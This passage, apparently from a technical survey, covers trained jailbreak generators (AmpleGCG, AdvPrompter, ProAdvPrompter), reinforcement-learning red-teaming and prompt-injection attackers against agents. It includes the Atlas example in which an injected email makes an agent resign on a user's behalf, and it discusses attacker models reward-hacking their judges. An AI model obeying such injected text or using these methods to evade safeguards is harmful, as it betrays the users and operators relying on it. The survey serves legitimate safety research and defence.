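Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, ran the search once and trained a model on the results. They used GCG to search for suffixes that elicit a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is". At the end, GCG keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss.

Liao and Sun plotted every candidate suffix from a run on one request and found that some with a low loss failed while many with a higher loss succeeded. When low-loss suffixes failed, the first token of the opening had a much higher loss than the later ones. The loss scores each token as if the earlier tokens of the opening were already in place, but a model generating text has to produce the first one itself. If it starts with "Sorry" instead, the later tokens' high probabilities don't matter.

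Suppose a harmless request has a wanted opening of ten tokens, and a search has found two suffixes.

| Suffix | Probability of first token | Probability of each later token | Loss | Loss with weights 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.99 | 3.09 | 3.02 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 3.72 | 1.20 |

GCG would return suffix A. Under greedy decoding, however, only suffix B is sure to produce the opening, since each of its tokens has a probability above one half. (The last column shows a different weighting, used by AdvPrompter and explained below.)

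Liao and Sun tested every candidate suffix from the search on 30 AdvBench requests, roughly 200,000 per request instead of one. The share of requests with at least one success rose from 20 to 77 per cent on Llama 2 Chat and from 93 to 100 per cent on Vicuna. Much of this rise could come from the larger number of tries. However, each request that the search solved on Llama 2 Chat had many successful suffixes, 12,321 on average, or around 6 per cent of the candidates.

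Keeping all the successful suffixes lets the attacker model learn a distribution over suffixes that work. With one suffix per request, it would learn from a single answer, chosen by a criterion that only partly predicts success. But the requests that are easiest to solve would dominate the training data if all their suffixes were used, so Liao and Sun used 200 successful suffixes for each request, according to *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which describes a successor to their model.

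### A generator trained on GCG's successes

To collect training data, Liao and Sun ran GCG on 445 AdvBench requests and kept the 318 for which it found suffixes that worked on both Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. A suffix worked if the model's response contained no refusal phrase from a fixed list and a classifier rated the response harmful. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write a suffix for a given request.

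They tested the resulting generator, AmpleGCG, on 100 other requests. They chose 56 of these from requests that GCG had failed to solve on Llama 2 Chat. The table gives the percentage of requests solved on that model. The shared search optimizes one suffix on 25 training requests at once and applies it unchanged to new requests.

| Method | Suffixes tried per request | All 100 requests | The 56 earlier failures |
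|---|---|---|---|
| Individual search, lowest loss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Individual search, all candidates | 192,000 | 16 | 0 |
| Shared search, lowest loss | 1 | 39 | 27 |
| Shared search, best of each step | 257 | 94 | 80 |
| AmpleGCG | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| AmpleGCG | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The 56 requests were chosen because individual search failed on them, so its score of zero is guaranteed and the comparison makes it look worse than it is. The shared search's two figures also contradict each other. If it solved 45 of the 56 hard requests, it could have solved at most 89 of all 100, not 94.

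Even so, the trained model solved requests that its teacher had not. The shared search also solved most of them, so these requests were not especially resistant to suffixes. A suffix that works on one request often works on others, but individual search cannot use this because it handles each request separately. AmpleGCG was trained on 318 requests together, and its amortization gap on the 56 requests is negative.

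None of AmpleGCG's suffixes matched any from the individual searches. They also differed more from one another. Their average edit distance (the number of single-character or single-token changes needed to turn one string into another) was 70 for 200 suffixes, compared with 28 for the search candidates. GCG changes one token at a time, so its candidates tend to resemble each other. Because the suffixes are gibberish, it is hard to tell whether different strings exploit different weaknesses.

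AmpleGCG solved 99 per cent of the requests in MaliciousInstruct, a collection with other kinds of harmful request and other phrasings, using 200 suffixes per request. To test closed models, Liao and Sun trained a version on suffixes from four open models and used stricter judges. With 200 suffixes per request, this attacker solved 74 and 92 per cent of 50 requests on two versions of GPT-3.5, but only 6 per cent on the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

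### AdvPrompter's loss

AdvPrompter, the attacker model built by Paulus and colleagues, repeats the search throughout training instead of running it once beforehand. For a request x, a suffix q and a wanted opening y, it tries to minimize

L(x, q, y) = −Σ (1/t) log p_m(y_t | x, q, y_<t) − λ Σ log p_b(q_t | x, q_<t).

The first sum is over the tokens of the opening, where p_m denotes the target model's probabilities and y_<t the tokens before position t. The factor 1/t gives the first token a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. In the example above, this weighting reverses the ranking and puts suffix B well ahead.

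The second sum runs over the tokens of the suffix and penalizes suffixes that are improbable under p_b, the distribution given by the base version of Llama 2 7B. λ sets the strength of this penalty, which keeps the suffixes readable, much as the third term in Li and colleagues' objective does for whole prompts.

The attacker model starts as a copy of the same base model. It takes only the request as input, because the wanted opening can be derived from the request by a simple rule. The aim is what Amos calls objective-based training of the model's weights θ, with L as the objective.

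Following the gradient of L with respect to θ does not work because no gradient passes through the choice of a token. A small change in θ usually leaves the chosen token the same, so the loss stays flat until the token changes, then jumps.

Paulus and colleagues describe a second difficulty, which would remain even if gradients could pass through the choice of tokens. Each token the attacker model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so an adjustment that improves an early token also changes the input for every later one. They compare this to a robot arm, where turning one joint moves all the segments beyond it. Training is much more stable with a fixed suffix as the target, because the model then predicts each token from the target's earlier tokens rather than its own.

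### Alternating between search and fitting

To get such fixed targets, Paulus and colleagues treat the suffix q as a separate variable that should match what the attacker model writes. They then replace this strict requirement with a penalty on suffixes that are improbable under the attacker model, and the problem becomes

min over θ of Σ min over q of [L(x, q, y) − λ log p_θ(q | x)].

AdvPrompter alternates between two steps. In one, it fixes θ and works on the inner problem, which is a search for a good suffix. In the other, it fixes the suffixes, so that only the penalty depends on θ, and minimizes the penalty by training the attacker model on those suffixes in the ordinary way.

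The search builds a suffix from left to right. For each unfinished suffix, it samples 48 possible next tokens from the attacker model and uses the target model to compute the loss with each one added. It keeps four of the extended suffixes, drawn at random with a preference for low loss, and repeats this for up to 30 tokens. Keeping four instead of only the best gave noticeably better results, since the token with the lowest loss at one step may not lead to the best complete suffix.

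Fitting the attacker model improves the search because it changes which tokens the search tries. If the model gives a useful token a probability of 0.01, that token has about a 38 per cent chance of appearing among 48 independent samples. If training raises the probability to 0.05, the chance becomes 91 per cent. (AdvPrompter samples without repeats, which makes both figures somewhat higher.) Paulus and colleagues saw this effect during training. At first, their search found worse suffixes than AutoDAN, a slower method that uses gradients to look for readable suffixes, but later its suffixes were as good or better.

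The suffixes found by search go into a replay buffer, which holds 256 examples and gives priority to suffixes that succeeded and those with a low loss. After each search on a batch of eight requests, the attacker model gets eight small updates on samples from the buffer. It can therefore learn from the same suffix several times, and examples from earlier rounds help preserve variety. Including success in the priority also avoids relying on loss alone, which was misleading for GCG.

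The loop has trouble getting started when nearly every suffix fails. On Llama 2 Chat, AdvPrompter succeeded on only 7.7 per cent of test requests with ten tries each. Paulus and colleagues then trained another attacker model on suffixes found against the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, a less resistant target, before starting the loop on Llama 2 Chat. This raised the success rate to 46.1 per cent.

### Probabilities without gradients

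GCG needs the target model's weights because it uses gradients to shortlist tokens. AdvPrompter gets its shortlist from the attacker model and needs only the probability of the wanted opening from the target model. It could therefore work through an interface that returns log-probabilities for a given text, but not through one that returns only generated text.

Paulus and colleagues conclude that token gradients are not crucial for finding such suffixes, especially readable ones. Requiring readability already rules out most tokens, and gradients are only a rough guide for choosing among the rest.

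For their most direct evidence, they replaced AutoDAN's gradient-based shortlist with the predictions of a trained AdvPrompter and left most of the method unchanged. On 20 requests, the modified version succeeded at least as often as the original, in about a tenth of the time. But AdvPrompter had already learned about the target model from many thousands of test runs during training. The experiment shows that this knowledge can replace gradients, but not that a search without either would do as well. It also provides little evidence about gibberish suffixes like AmpleGCG's, which all came from a gradient-based search.

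### The failed attempt with PPO

Paulus and colleagues also tried training the attacker model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for fine-tuning language models. In PPO, the model writes a complete suffix, the suffix receives a reward, and the model is updated to make the tokens of better-than-expected suffixes more probable. The reward was one minus the weighted loss for the wanted opening, and a penalty kept the attacker model close to its starting point.

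When PPO was trained on a single request to Vicuna, the reward rose and PPO found a suffix that worked, as a search would. On the full training set, the loss fell much less than with AdvPrompter, and the success rate did not improve.

Paulus and colleagues suggest two reasons. The attacker model chooses from 32,000 tokens at each step, while an earlier project that used a similar approach for prompts limited the vocabulary to between 50 and 200 tokens. Rewards are also sparse because few suffixes succeed, whereas most responses are already decent in ordinary chat training with PPO.

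The second reason needs some qualification, because the reward depended on the loss, which varies even among failures. A more basic difference may be the amount of feedback. AdvPrompter's search compares dozens of alternatives at each position, which identifies the token that helped. PPO gets one reward for up to 30 tokens and has to divide the credit among them.

The PPO experiment also used only one implementation and one target model, and it started from a base model that had not been trained on successful suffixes. Li and colleagues' attacker model did learn from the target model's probabilities without a search for each token, though it used DPO and had first had supervised training. The PPO result is therefore weak evidence against reward-based training in general.

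### What the judge counts as success

By default, Paulus and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list of phrases that usually signal refusal. This rule makes errors in both directions. One response apologized but then gave the harmful information, so it counted as a failure. In another case, the suffix changed the request so much that the target model gave harmless advice, which counted as a success.

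They therefore rescored some results with StrongREJECT, a judge that uses GPT-4 to rate how far a response fulfils the original request. The table gives ASR@10 and ASR@1 on test requests as percentages. AutoDAN and GCG each use a shared suffix here.

| Target model | Method | ASR@10, keywords | ASR@10, StrongREJECT | ASR@1, keywords | ASR@1, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | AdvPrompter | 87.5 | 72.8 | 33.4 | 22.7 |
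| Vicuna 7B | AutoDAN | 84.9 | 71.7 | 63.2 | 51.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 82.7 | 69.0 | 36.7 | 46.0 |
| Mistral 7B | AdvPrompter | 96.1 | 85.5 | 54.3 | 35.1 |
| Mistral 7B | AutoDAN | 86.5 | 71.3 | 51.9 | 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B | GCG | 99.0 | 89.3 | 46.2 | 41.4 |

With ten tries, the stricter judge lowers every figure by about 10 to 15 percentage points and leaves the methods in the same order. Paulus and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge does not affect the ranking, but with a single try on Mistral, AdvPrompter loses 19 points and falls from first place to second, behind GCG. On Vicuna, GCG's single-try figure rises, so the keyword rule must have rejected some responses that StrongREJECT rated as at least partly harmful.

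The two kinds of figure also measure different things. StrongREJECT scores each response from 0 to 1, with about 0.5 for harmful content in the form of a story or joke. The ASR figures average the best score for each request, so a figure of 72.8 does not mean that 72.8 per cent of the attacks worked. Some of the drop comes from partial credit and some from false successes, and the averages do not show how much comes from each.

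Paulus and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results for AdvPrompter in their 2024 preprint. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, they called its results "highly competitive" on two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench.

### A second stage that trains only on successes

*ProAdvPrompter* (Di, He and colleagues, 2025) traces many of AdvPrompter's false successes to suffixes that turn a harmful request into a harmless one. In one example, the suffix turned a request about making a bomb into a request for a "bomb pop cake", and the target model supplied a cake recipe. AdvPrompter's loss does not prevent this, because the suffix is readable and the wanted opening, which also suits an answer about cake, is still probable. If the keyword rule passes the response, the suffix gets priority in the replay buffer and the attacker model learns to write similar suffixes.

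Di and colleagues made two changes. One was to put each request into a fixed template, borrowed from other researchers, that states what the response should contain. This makes it harder for a suffix to change the subject.

They also added a second training stage. The first stage uses AdvPrompter's search and trains on the best suffix found for each request, even if it fails, because a suffix that almost works may lead to one that does. In the second stage, the attacker model writes several complete suffixes for each request, the target model responds to them, and a judge identifies the successful ones. A filter removes requests that already have many successful suffixes, so training concentrates on the harder requests. The attacker model then trains on the remaining successful suffixes, and the process repeats. An optional DPO step also uses the failures.

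The second stage replaces token-by-token search with sampling and needs only the target model's text output. Di and colleagues report that ProAdvPrompter took 20 per cent less time to train on Llama 3 8B. Given ten tries per request, it succeeded on 99.7 per cent of AdvBench requests against Llama 2 Chat and 97.1 per cent against Llama 3, about twice the rates of earlier work.

These results are not due to the trained attacker alone. Judged by a keyword-type rule, the template by itself succeeded on 99 to 100 per cent of requests to two Vicuna models and Mistral, so a suffix could add almost nothing. The Llama models are a better test because they resist more, but the attacks on them also used the template. Di and colleagues found in separate tests that both the template and the filter helped.

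### What the attacker model inherits

An attacker model learns to write prompts in the same form as those it was trained on. AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter and ProAdvPrompter all learn to add a short suffix to a single message, so they never learn to rephrase the request or lead up to it over several turns. Liao and Sun point out that the same kind of training would work with successful prompts from any other method.

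A trained attacker also picks up the style of the prompts it learns from. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. Against Vicuna 7B, AdvPrompter's suffixes have an average perplexity of 12, compared with about 91,000 for GCG's shared suffixes. AmpleGCG learned from GCG and also writes gibberish, which a provider can filter out by rejecting messages with high perplexity. But when Liao and Sun added readable text to lower the average perplexity of the whole message, AmpleGCG succeeded on 80 per cent of requests despite the filter. They also argue that ordinary safety training struggles to cover gibberish because real users rarely type it.

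A trained attacker can succeed where its teacher failed, as AmpleGCG showed on the 56 requests that individual GCG had not solved. The judge's errors are harder to avoid, because failed prompts that it wrongly accepts enter the training data as successes. Liao and Sun acknowledge that false positives remained after filtering, and suggest that stricter judges in data collection might also improve transfer to GPT-4.

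In slides from 2025, Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed opening such as "Sure, here is" is a limited target, and propose using a language model as judge or searching over different openings. A judge would be awkward to use inside AdvPrompter's search because it would need a complete response for each candidate token, while the loss for a fixed opening needs only one run of the target model per candidate. ProAdvPrompter's second stage avoids generating all those responses by judging only finished suffixes.

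A defence built from the attacker's output can have the same limits. Paulus and colleagues had AdvPrompter write 2,000 adversarial prompts for each of two target models, then fine-tuned each model to refuse them. With six tries per validation request, AdvPrompter's success rate fell from 81.8 to 3.8 per cent on Vicuna and from 93.3 to 1.9 per cent on Mistral, and the models lost almost no general knowledge. When they resumed training the attacker against the fine-tuned models, it found suffixes that the fine-tuning had not covered, and its success rate rose back to roughly a third of its earlier level.

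## Training an attacker by reward alone

The attacker models in the previous section learned from prompts that a search had found. An attacker model can also learn without such examples, using only a judge's scores. It writes a prompt, the target model responds, the judge scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the attacker model so that high-scoring prompts become more likely. This training needs only the target model's text output, not its weights or probabilities.

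In the simplest version, a prompt x with score R changes the attacker model's weights θ by an amount proportional to

(R − b) · ∇ log p_θ(x),

where b is the average score in the batch. The gradient ∇ log p_θ(x) is the direction that makes x more probable, so prompts that score above average become more likely and the others less likely. PPO, the algorithm that failed in AdvPrompter, trains a second model to estimate what score to expect. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does without that model and compares each attempt with others in its group, as *PISmith* (2026) explains.

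### Attacking a chatbot from 2022

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used this loop to look for questions that drew offensive replies from Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The attacker model was also a version of Gopher. The judge was a smaller model fine-tuned to estimate the probability r that a reply was offensive.

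Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had the attacker model, not yet fine-tuned, write half a million questions to ask someone. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7 per cent of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the attacker on those 18,444 questions. They then trained it with the reward −log(1 − r), or −3 if the text contained no question mark. This reward is 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. A penalty on the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model discouraged the attacker from writing the same question every time.

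With the weakest penalty, over 40 per cent of questions drew an offensive reply. But 78 per cent of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker model had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. With the strongest penalty, the attacker's questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human testers. Of the human testers' questions, 36 per cent were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 per cent of the questions from attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

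### When no prompt succeeds

A hit rate of 3.7 per cent gives about 37 successes in a batch of 1,000, which is plenty to learn from. A target model with more safety training may give none. Suppose the judge scores each response 1 or 0, and the attacker model starts with a hit rate of one in 100,000. The chance of at least one success in a batch of 1,000 is

1 − 0.99999^1000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of batches, every score is 0, so the average is 0 and R − b is 0 for every prompt. The scores then give no indication of which prompts to make more likely. If there is a KL penalty, it is the only part of the objective still acting, and it pulls the attacker model back towards its starting point.

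| Hit rate | Expected successes per batch | Batches with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | over 99.9% |

The first success takes 100,000 queries on average. Even if training on that success doubled the hit rate, the next batch would have only a 2 per cent chance of another. This is the sparse-reward problem, and most solutions either raise the initial hit rate or give failed prompts scores that differ from one another.

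Fine-tuning on early successes, as Perez and colleagues did, raises the hit rate, and so does adding an easier target. According to *PISmith*, a 2025 method called RL-Hammer trains one attacker model against an undefended and a defended target together. If one prompt in 20 works on the undefended target, a batch of 1,000 yields about 50 successes from the start. Learning from these successes helps against the defended target only if it also brings the attacker's prompts closer to working there.

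*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses separate rewards for the prompt and for its effect. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B, before this training, surrounded its attempt with commentary that revealed the purpose and simply rephrased the forbidden request, and the target refused. The attempt would have earned almost nothing for its effect and relatively little for the prompt. A failed attempt that followed the assigned strategy more closely would have scored higher on the prompt, so training could favour it. An attacker model could therefore keep improving the form of its prompts without getting the target to comply.

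A judge that returns a probability r can also rank failed attempts, but the reward has to preserve the differences between them. Raising r from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to the reward used by Perez and colleagues, while it would add 2.3 to a reward of log r. Transluce's propensity bound, which Schwettmann describes as a smoother reward, addresses the same problem for rare behaviours.

### A bonus for novelty

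Once an attacker model does find successful prompts, mode collapse becomes a risk. A KL penalty with weight β counters it by making the ideal distribution proportional to

p_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β),

where p_ref is the starting model's distribution and R(x) is the prompt's average score. If β is small, this is still very concentrated. At β = 0.001, a prompt that scores 0.01 higher than another gains a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, in relative probability.

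Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, used that value of β. They found that larger values made the prompts more varied but less effective, so they added a reward for being different from earlier prompts. Their attacker model maximizes

E[R(y) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)] + λ_E · entropy − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref).

B₁ is the negative of the prompt's overlap with all earlier prompts, measured in short runs of words. B₂ is the negative of its cosine similarity to them, computed from embeddings, so it also penalizes paraphrases. These two novelty terms lower a prompt's reward each time the attacker model returns to it, whereas the entropy term rewards randomness regardless of what the model has already written. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the entropy term alone did not reduce the overlap in wording between prompts.

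The weights matter. In a simplified example with a single novelty term, the reward is the judge's score minus w times the similarity to earlier prompts.

| Prompt | Judge's score | Similarity | Reward, w = 1 | Reward, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar success | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | −3.10 |
| Newer success | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| New failure | 0.0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The newer success gets the highest reward when w = 1, but the failure gets it when w = 5, so training would then favour prompts that are merely unusual. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weights need tuning, although they used the same ones in all their experiments.

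The attacker model was the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. Against Dolly-v2-7B, an open instruction-following model from 2023, the novelty bonus produced more effective and more varied prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the attacker found 196 prompts that led to responses the judge classified as toxic. If that run generated 40,000 prompts, as the other instruction-following experiments did, the hit rate was about 0.5 per cent. Sixteen people made 100 attempts in total and found no such prompts.

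### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, build variety into the training goal itself. They use a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. If three prompts had rewards of 6, 3 and 1, the ideal attacker model would write them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. The reward for a prompt is

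R(x) = exp( (1/β) · E[log r(x, y)] ) · p_ref(x)^(1/γ),

where r is the judge's probability that the response is toxic, averaged on a logarithmic scale over several responses. The second factor favours natural-sounding prompts, and β and γ set how sharply the reward depends on each factor.

To sample in proportion to R, the attacker model needs p_θ(x) = R(x)/Z for every prompt, where Z is the sum of all the rewards. Training therefore minimizes

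(log Z + log p_θ(x) − log R(x))²,

and learns an estimate of Z along with the weights. This loss can use a prompt from any source. Lee and colleagues draw about half the training prompts from a replay buffer and the rest from the current attacker model, often at a changed temperature to encourage exploration.

The weights β and γ are hard to balance. In one example, two prompts elicit responses with nearly equal toxicity scores, but their naturalness terms are −83 and −26 on a log scale. Sampling in proportion to reward would choose the second prompt more than 10^24 times as often as the first. Giving naturalness less weight gives the attacker model more freedom to produce odd text that happens to score well.

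Lee and colleagues deal with this by refitting. They save the prompts found during GFlowNet training that pass a threshold on both toxicity and naturalness. They then fine-tune the original pretrained model on these prompts, giving each one equal weight regardless of its reward.

The next table shows results for attacker models trained against Gemma 2B, a small safety-trained model from 2024, and then tested on other models. Each figure is the percentage of 1,024 prompts that the judge, Llama Guard, classified as successful, averaged over five runs.

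| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 70B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five examples, no training | 18.3 | 8.1 | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GFlowNet | 11.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 43.6 |
| GFlowNet with refitting | 85.2 | 27.4 | 52.0 | 66.6 |

Plain reinforcement learning produced almost identical prompts, which either worked on another model nearly every time or not at all. GFlowNet training alone did worse on Gemma than an untrained model shown five examples. Refitting improved the results, but the first stage must find enough successful prompts. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, GFlowNet training collected 9,021 usable prompts, and the refitted attacker succeeded 62.7 per cent of the time. The novelty-bonus attacker found no usable prompts for refitting. Hong and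 colleagues reported 196 successes against the same model, but they used a different judge, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

The saved prompts can also help attack a new target. For each of five other models, Lee and colleagues rescored the prompts collected against Gemma 2B, kept those that worked, and refitted the attacker model on them without repeating the first stage. This raised the success rate well above that of direct transfer.

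They also fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma 2B to refuse prompts from each type of attacker. Only the copy trained on the refitted GFlowNet's prompts resisted the other attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and none of the other copies resisted the refitted GFlowNet. A model trained to refuse one repeated prompt is unlikely to refuse different ones.

GFlowNet training can still become unstable or collapse. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, report that noisy rewards from red-teaming speed up collapse. They compare prompts in pairs so that they don't need to estimate Z. If p_θ(x) = R(x)/Z for both prompts, dividing one equation by the other cancels Z. Their method also filters noisy rewards and discourages gibberish.

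### A separate goal for each attack

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, get much of the variety in their attacks from goals generated before training. They had a language model write thousands of goals, each with a criterion for judging success. For a harmless goal such as persuading the user to exercise daily, the criterion is whether the target model's response urges daily exercise. The attacker model receives the goal and a simple example attack. A second model then judges whether the response meets the criterion, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is the success score.

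The attacker model makes several attempts at each goal and sees its earlier ones. The full reward is a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_length.

R_example measures similarity to the example attack and applies only to the first attempt. R_diversity applies to later attempts and equals 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. R_length favours short prompts, since an attacker model could otherwise make its attempts look different by adding irrelevant text.

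Multiplying the scores prevents a high score from making up for a very low one. Suppose one attempt scores 1.0 for success and 0.1 for diversity, while another scores 0.5 on both. The first has the higher average (0.55 to 0.50), but the second has the higher product (0.25 to 0.10).

Two attempts can be about different things and still use the same trick, such as asking for a limerick. To measure differences in style, Beutel and colleagues embed the prompts as vectors and remove from each vector the part in the space spanned by the goals' embeddings. If φ is a prompt's embedding and P projects onto that space, the diversity reward uses φ − φP.

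They trained attackers the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. One task was indirect prompt injection, hiding an instruction in a web page or a tool's output so that a model follows it instead of the user's request. Across ten attempts at each of 1,102 test goals, the untrained attacker succeeded 2 per cent of the time, the single-attempt version 32 per cent, and the multi-attempt version 42 per cent. Rewarding the multi-attempt version for differences in style made its attacks more stylistically varied but lowered its success rate to 35 per cent.

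The other task was eliciting unsafe text. The success score was the average of two judges' scores, one for the specific goal and one from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. The table shows success according to each judge. Diversity is the average distance between prompts, and 0 means the prompts are identical.

| Attacker | Success, general judge | Success, specific goal | Diversity | Style diversity |
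|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one example | 1% | not reported | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus | 69% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Specific goals, single attempt | 89% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Specific goals, several attempts | 86% | 3% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Same, with style reward | 79% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The new attackers produced more varied attacks but were somewhat less successful, as scored by the general judge. Even the best of them rarely achieved the goal it was given. An attacker can get half the success score by satisfying the general judge without achieving its goal, and Beutel and colleagues observed that training often drifted towards this. It did not happen with prompt injection, where the specific criterion was the only success score.

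### Learning to satisfy the judge

Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model to increase the judge's score, whether or not the target model shows the behaviour the score is supposed to measure. Reward hacking occurs when the attacker learns to get high scores without eliciting that behaviour.

Some of Hong and colleagues' successes against Llama 2 were polite replies that were unhelpful but hardly toxic. When a prompt asked how to find out whether a cat is a good friend, Llama 2 replied that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient. The judge gave this a 98.7 per cent probability of being toxic. A reply claiming that college football is not a real activity scored 51 per cent. Hong and colleagues' system prompt told the model to explain when a question made no sense, which it did here, though wrongly. These cases weaken the comparison with human testers, who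 were trying to elicit toxic text and had far fewer chances to encounter the judge's mistakes.

Sparse rewards make reward hacking more likely. In the earlier example, one prompt in 100,000 truly succeeded. If the judge wrongly passes one response in 1,000, about 99 per cent of the rewarded prompts will be judge errors. If those errors follow a pattern, the attacker model can learn it long before it produces a true success. As it learns the pattern, its measured success rate will rise.

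The judge that supplied the reward cannot reveal the problem afterwards, but one that played no part in training can help if it does not make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard both to supply the reward and to measure success. Llama Guard reads the prompt along with the response, so an alarming prompt might make a mild answer look harmful. Their attacker trained against Llama 2 7B Chat scored 65 per cent on GPT-4o, slightly more than on Llama 2 itself. The attack may really have transferred, but the score is also consistent with the prompts having influenced the judge. Beutel and colleagues have seen some anecdotal evidence that narrower criteria reduce reward hacking, but they regard reward hacking as an open problem.

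### Attacks on agents

An agent acts through tools, so a program can often check whether an attack succeeded, for example by looking for a particular payment in the records. This leaves the judge less room for error. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trains an attacker called Slingshot to jailbreak another agent, the operator. Slingshot learns only by interacting with the environment, without example attacks. On very difficult tasks held out from training, it succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time against an operator running Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 1.7 per cent for the baseline. Without further training, it succeeded 56.0 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39.2 per cent against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model fine-tuned to resist such attacks.

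The expected number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 for the baseline to 1.3 for Slingshot. Each average covers only the tasks that attacker solved at least once, and Slingshot probably solved many that the baseline did not, so the averages do not compare the two on the same tasks. Still, an average of 1.3 means that Slingshot usually succeeded on its first attempt at the tasks it solved.

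*Learning to Inject* (2026) trains an attacker called AutoInject to write suffixes for prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools, AutoInject succeeded 58 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.49 per cent against GPT-5 Nano. The best fixed templates succeeded 23.6 and 1.6 per cent of the time against the same models.

AutoInject's reward also depends on whether the agent completes the user's own task. GPT-5 Nano completed the user's task 90.2 per cent of the time when attacked and 80.4 per cent when not attacked. A user whose task has succeeded has less reason to suspect that the agent also did something else. The attacker was less successful against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a separate filter in the service used to reach that model probably blocked some attacks, so the result reflects more than the model's own resistance.

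OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a trained attacker that the company used on its own product, Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click, type and read the user's email. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning to find injections that would make this agent carry out harmful tasks, some requiring tens or hundreds of steps. Success on such long tasks is rare and becomes apparent only at the end, so a single pass-or-fail score gives the attacker little to learn from.

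OpenAI lets the attacker test an injection before submitting it. A simulator runs the browser agent on the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection and can repeat this several times, so it still does some search for each instance even after training. It also sees reasoning that OpenAI hides from outside users, which should help it find attacks before they do.

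In one demonstration, the attacker placed an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but published no success rates or query counts from before or after that training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

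## What training an attacker costs and when it pays

Paulus and colleagues spent 16 hours and 12 minutes training AdvPrompter. Once trained, it writes a suffix in one or two seconds, while a separate search takes more than twenty minutes per request. Training therefore saves time overall only if the attacker model is then used on enough targets (requests or behaviours to elicit).

### What to count

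*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack's efficiency as the total compute or API cost of eliciting a harmful response. This includes training any auxiliary models, generating prompts, running the target model and judging its responses.

Limbach and colleagues' own attacker, IHO, builds on *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025), which samples prompts from a diffusion language model. Such a model fills in masked words over a series of steps and in any order, so it can start from a response and write the prompt that comes before it. Lüdke and colleagues use the model as released, while Limbach and colleagues train it with DPO on a judge's scores.

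Calls to the target model cost money or use compute, and the provider may notice them. OpenAI suspended the account of Limbach and colleagues during preliminary experiments, even though they had a research access grant for red-teaming.

Every response must also be judged, and IHO's training produces thousands of responses per cycle, so a slow judge would delay training. One judge that Limbach and colleagues considered was about three times as expensive to query as StrongREJECT, the one they chose. But StrongREJECT can overcount successes. When they used the untrained diffusion model against a version of Llama 3 with a defence called Circuit Breakers, StrongREJECT counted 36.7 per cent of requests as solved, but a human check of its positive verdicts confirmed only 11.7 per cent of requests. The cost per real success was therefore about three times what StrongREJECT's count implied.

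Finally, an attacker model may need retraining when the target model changes.

### The break-even number

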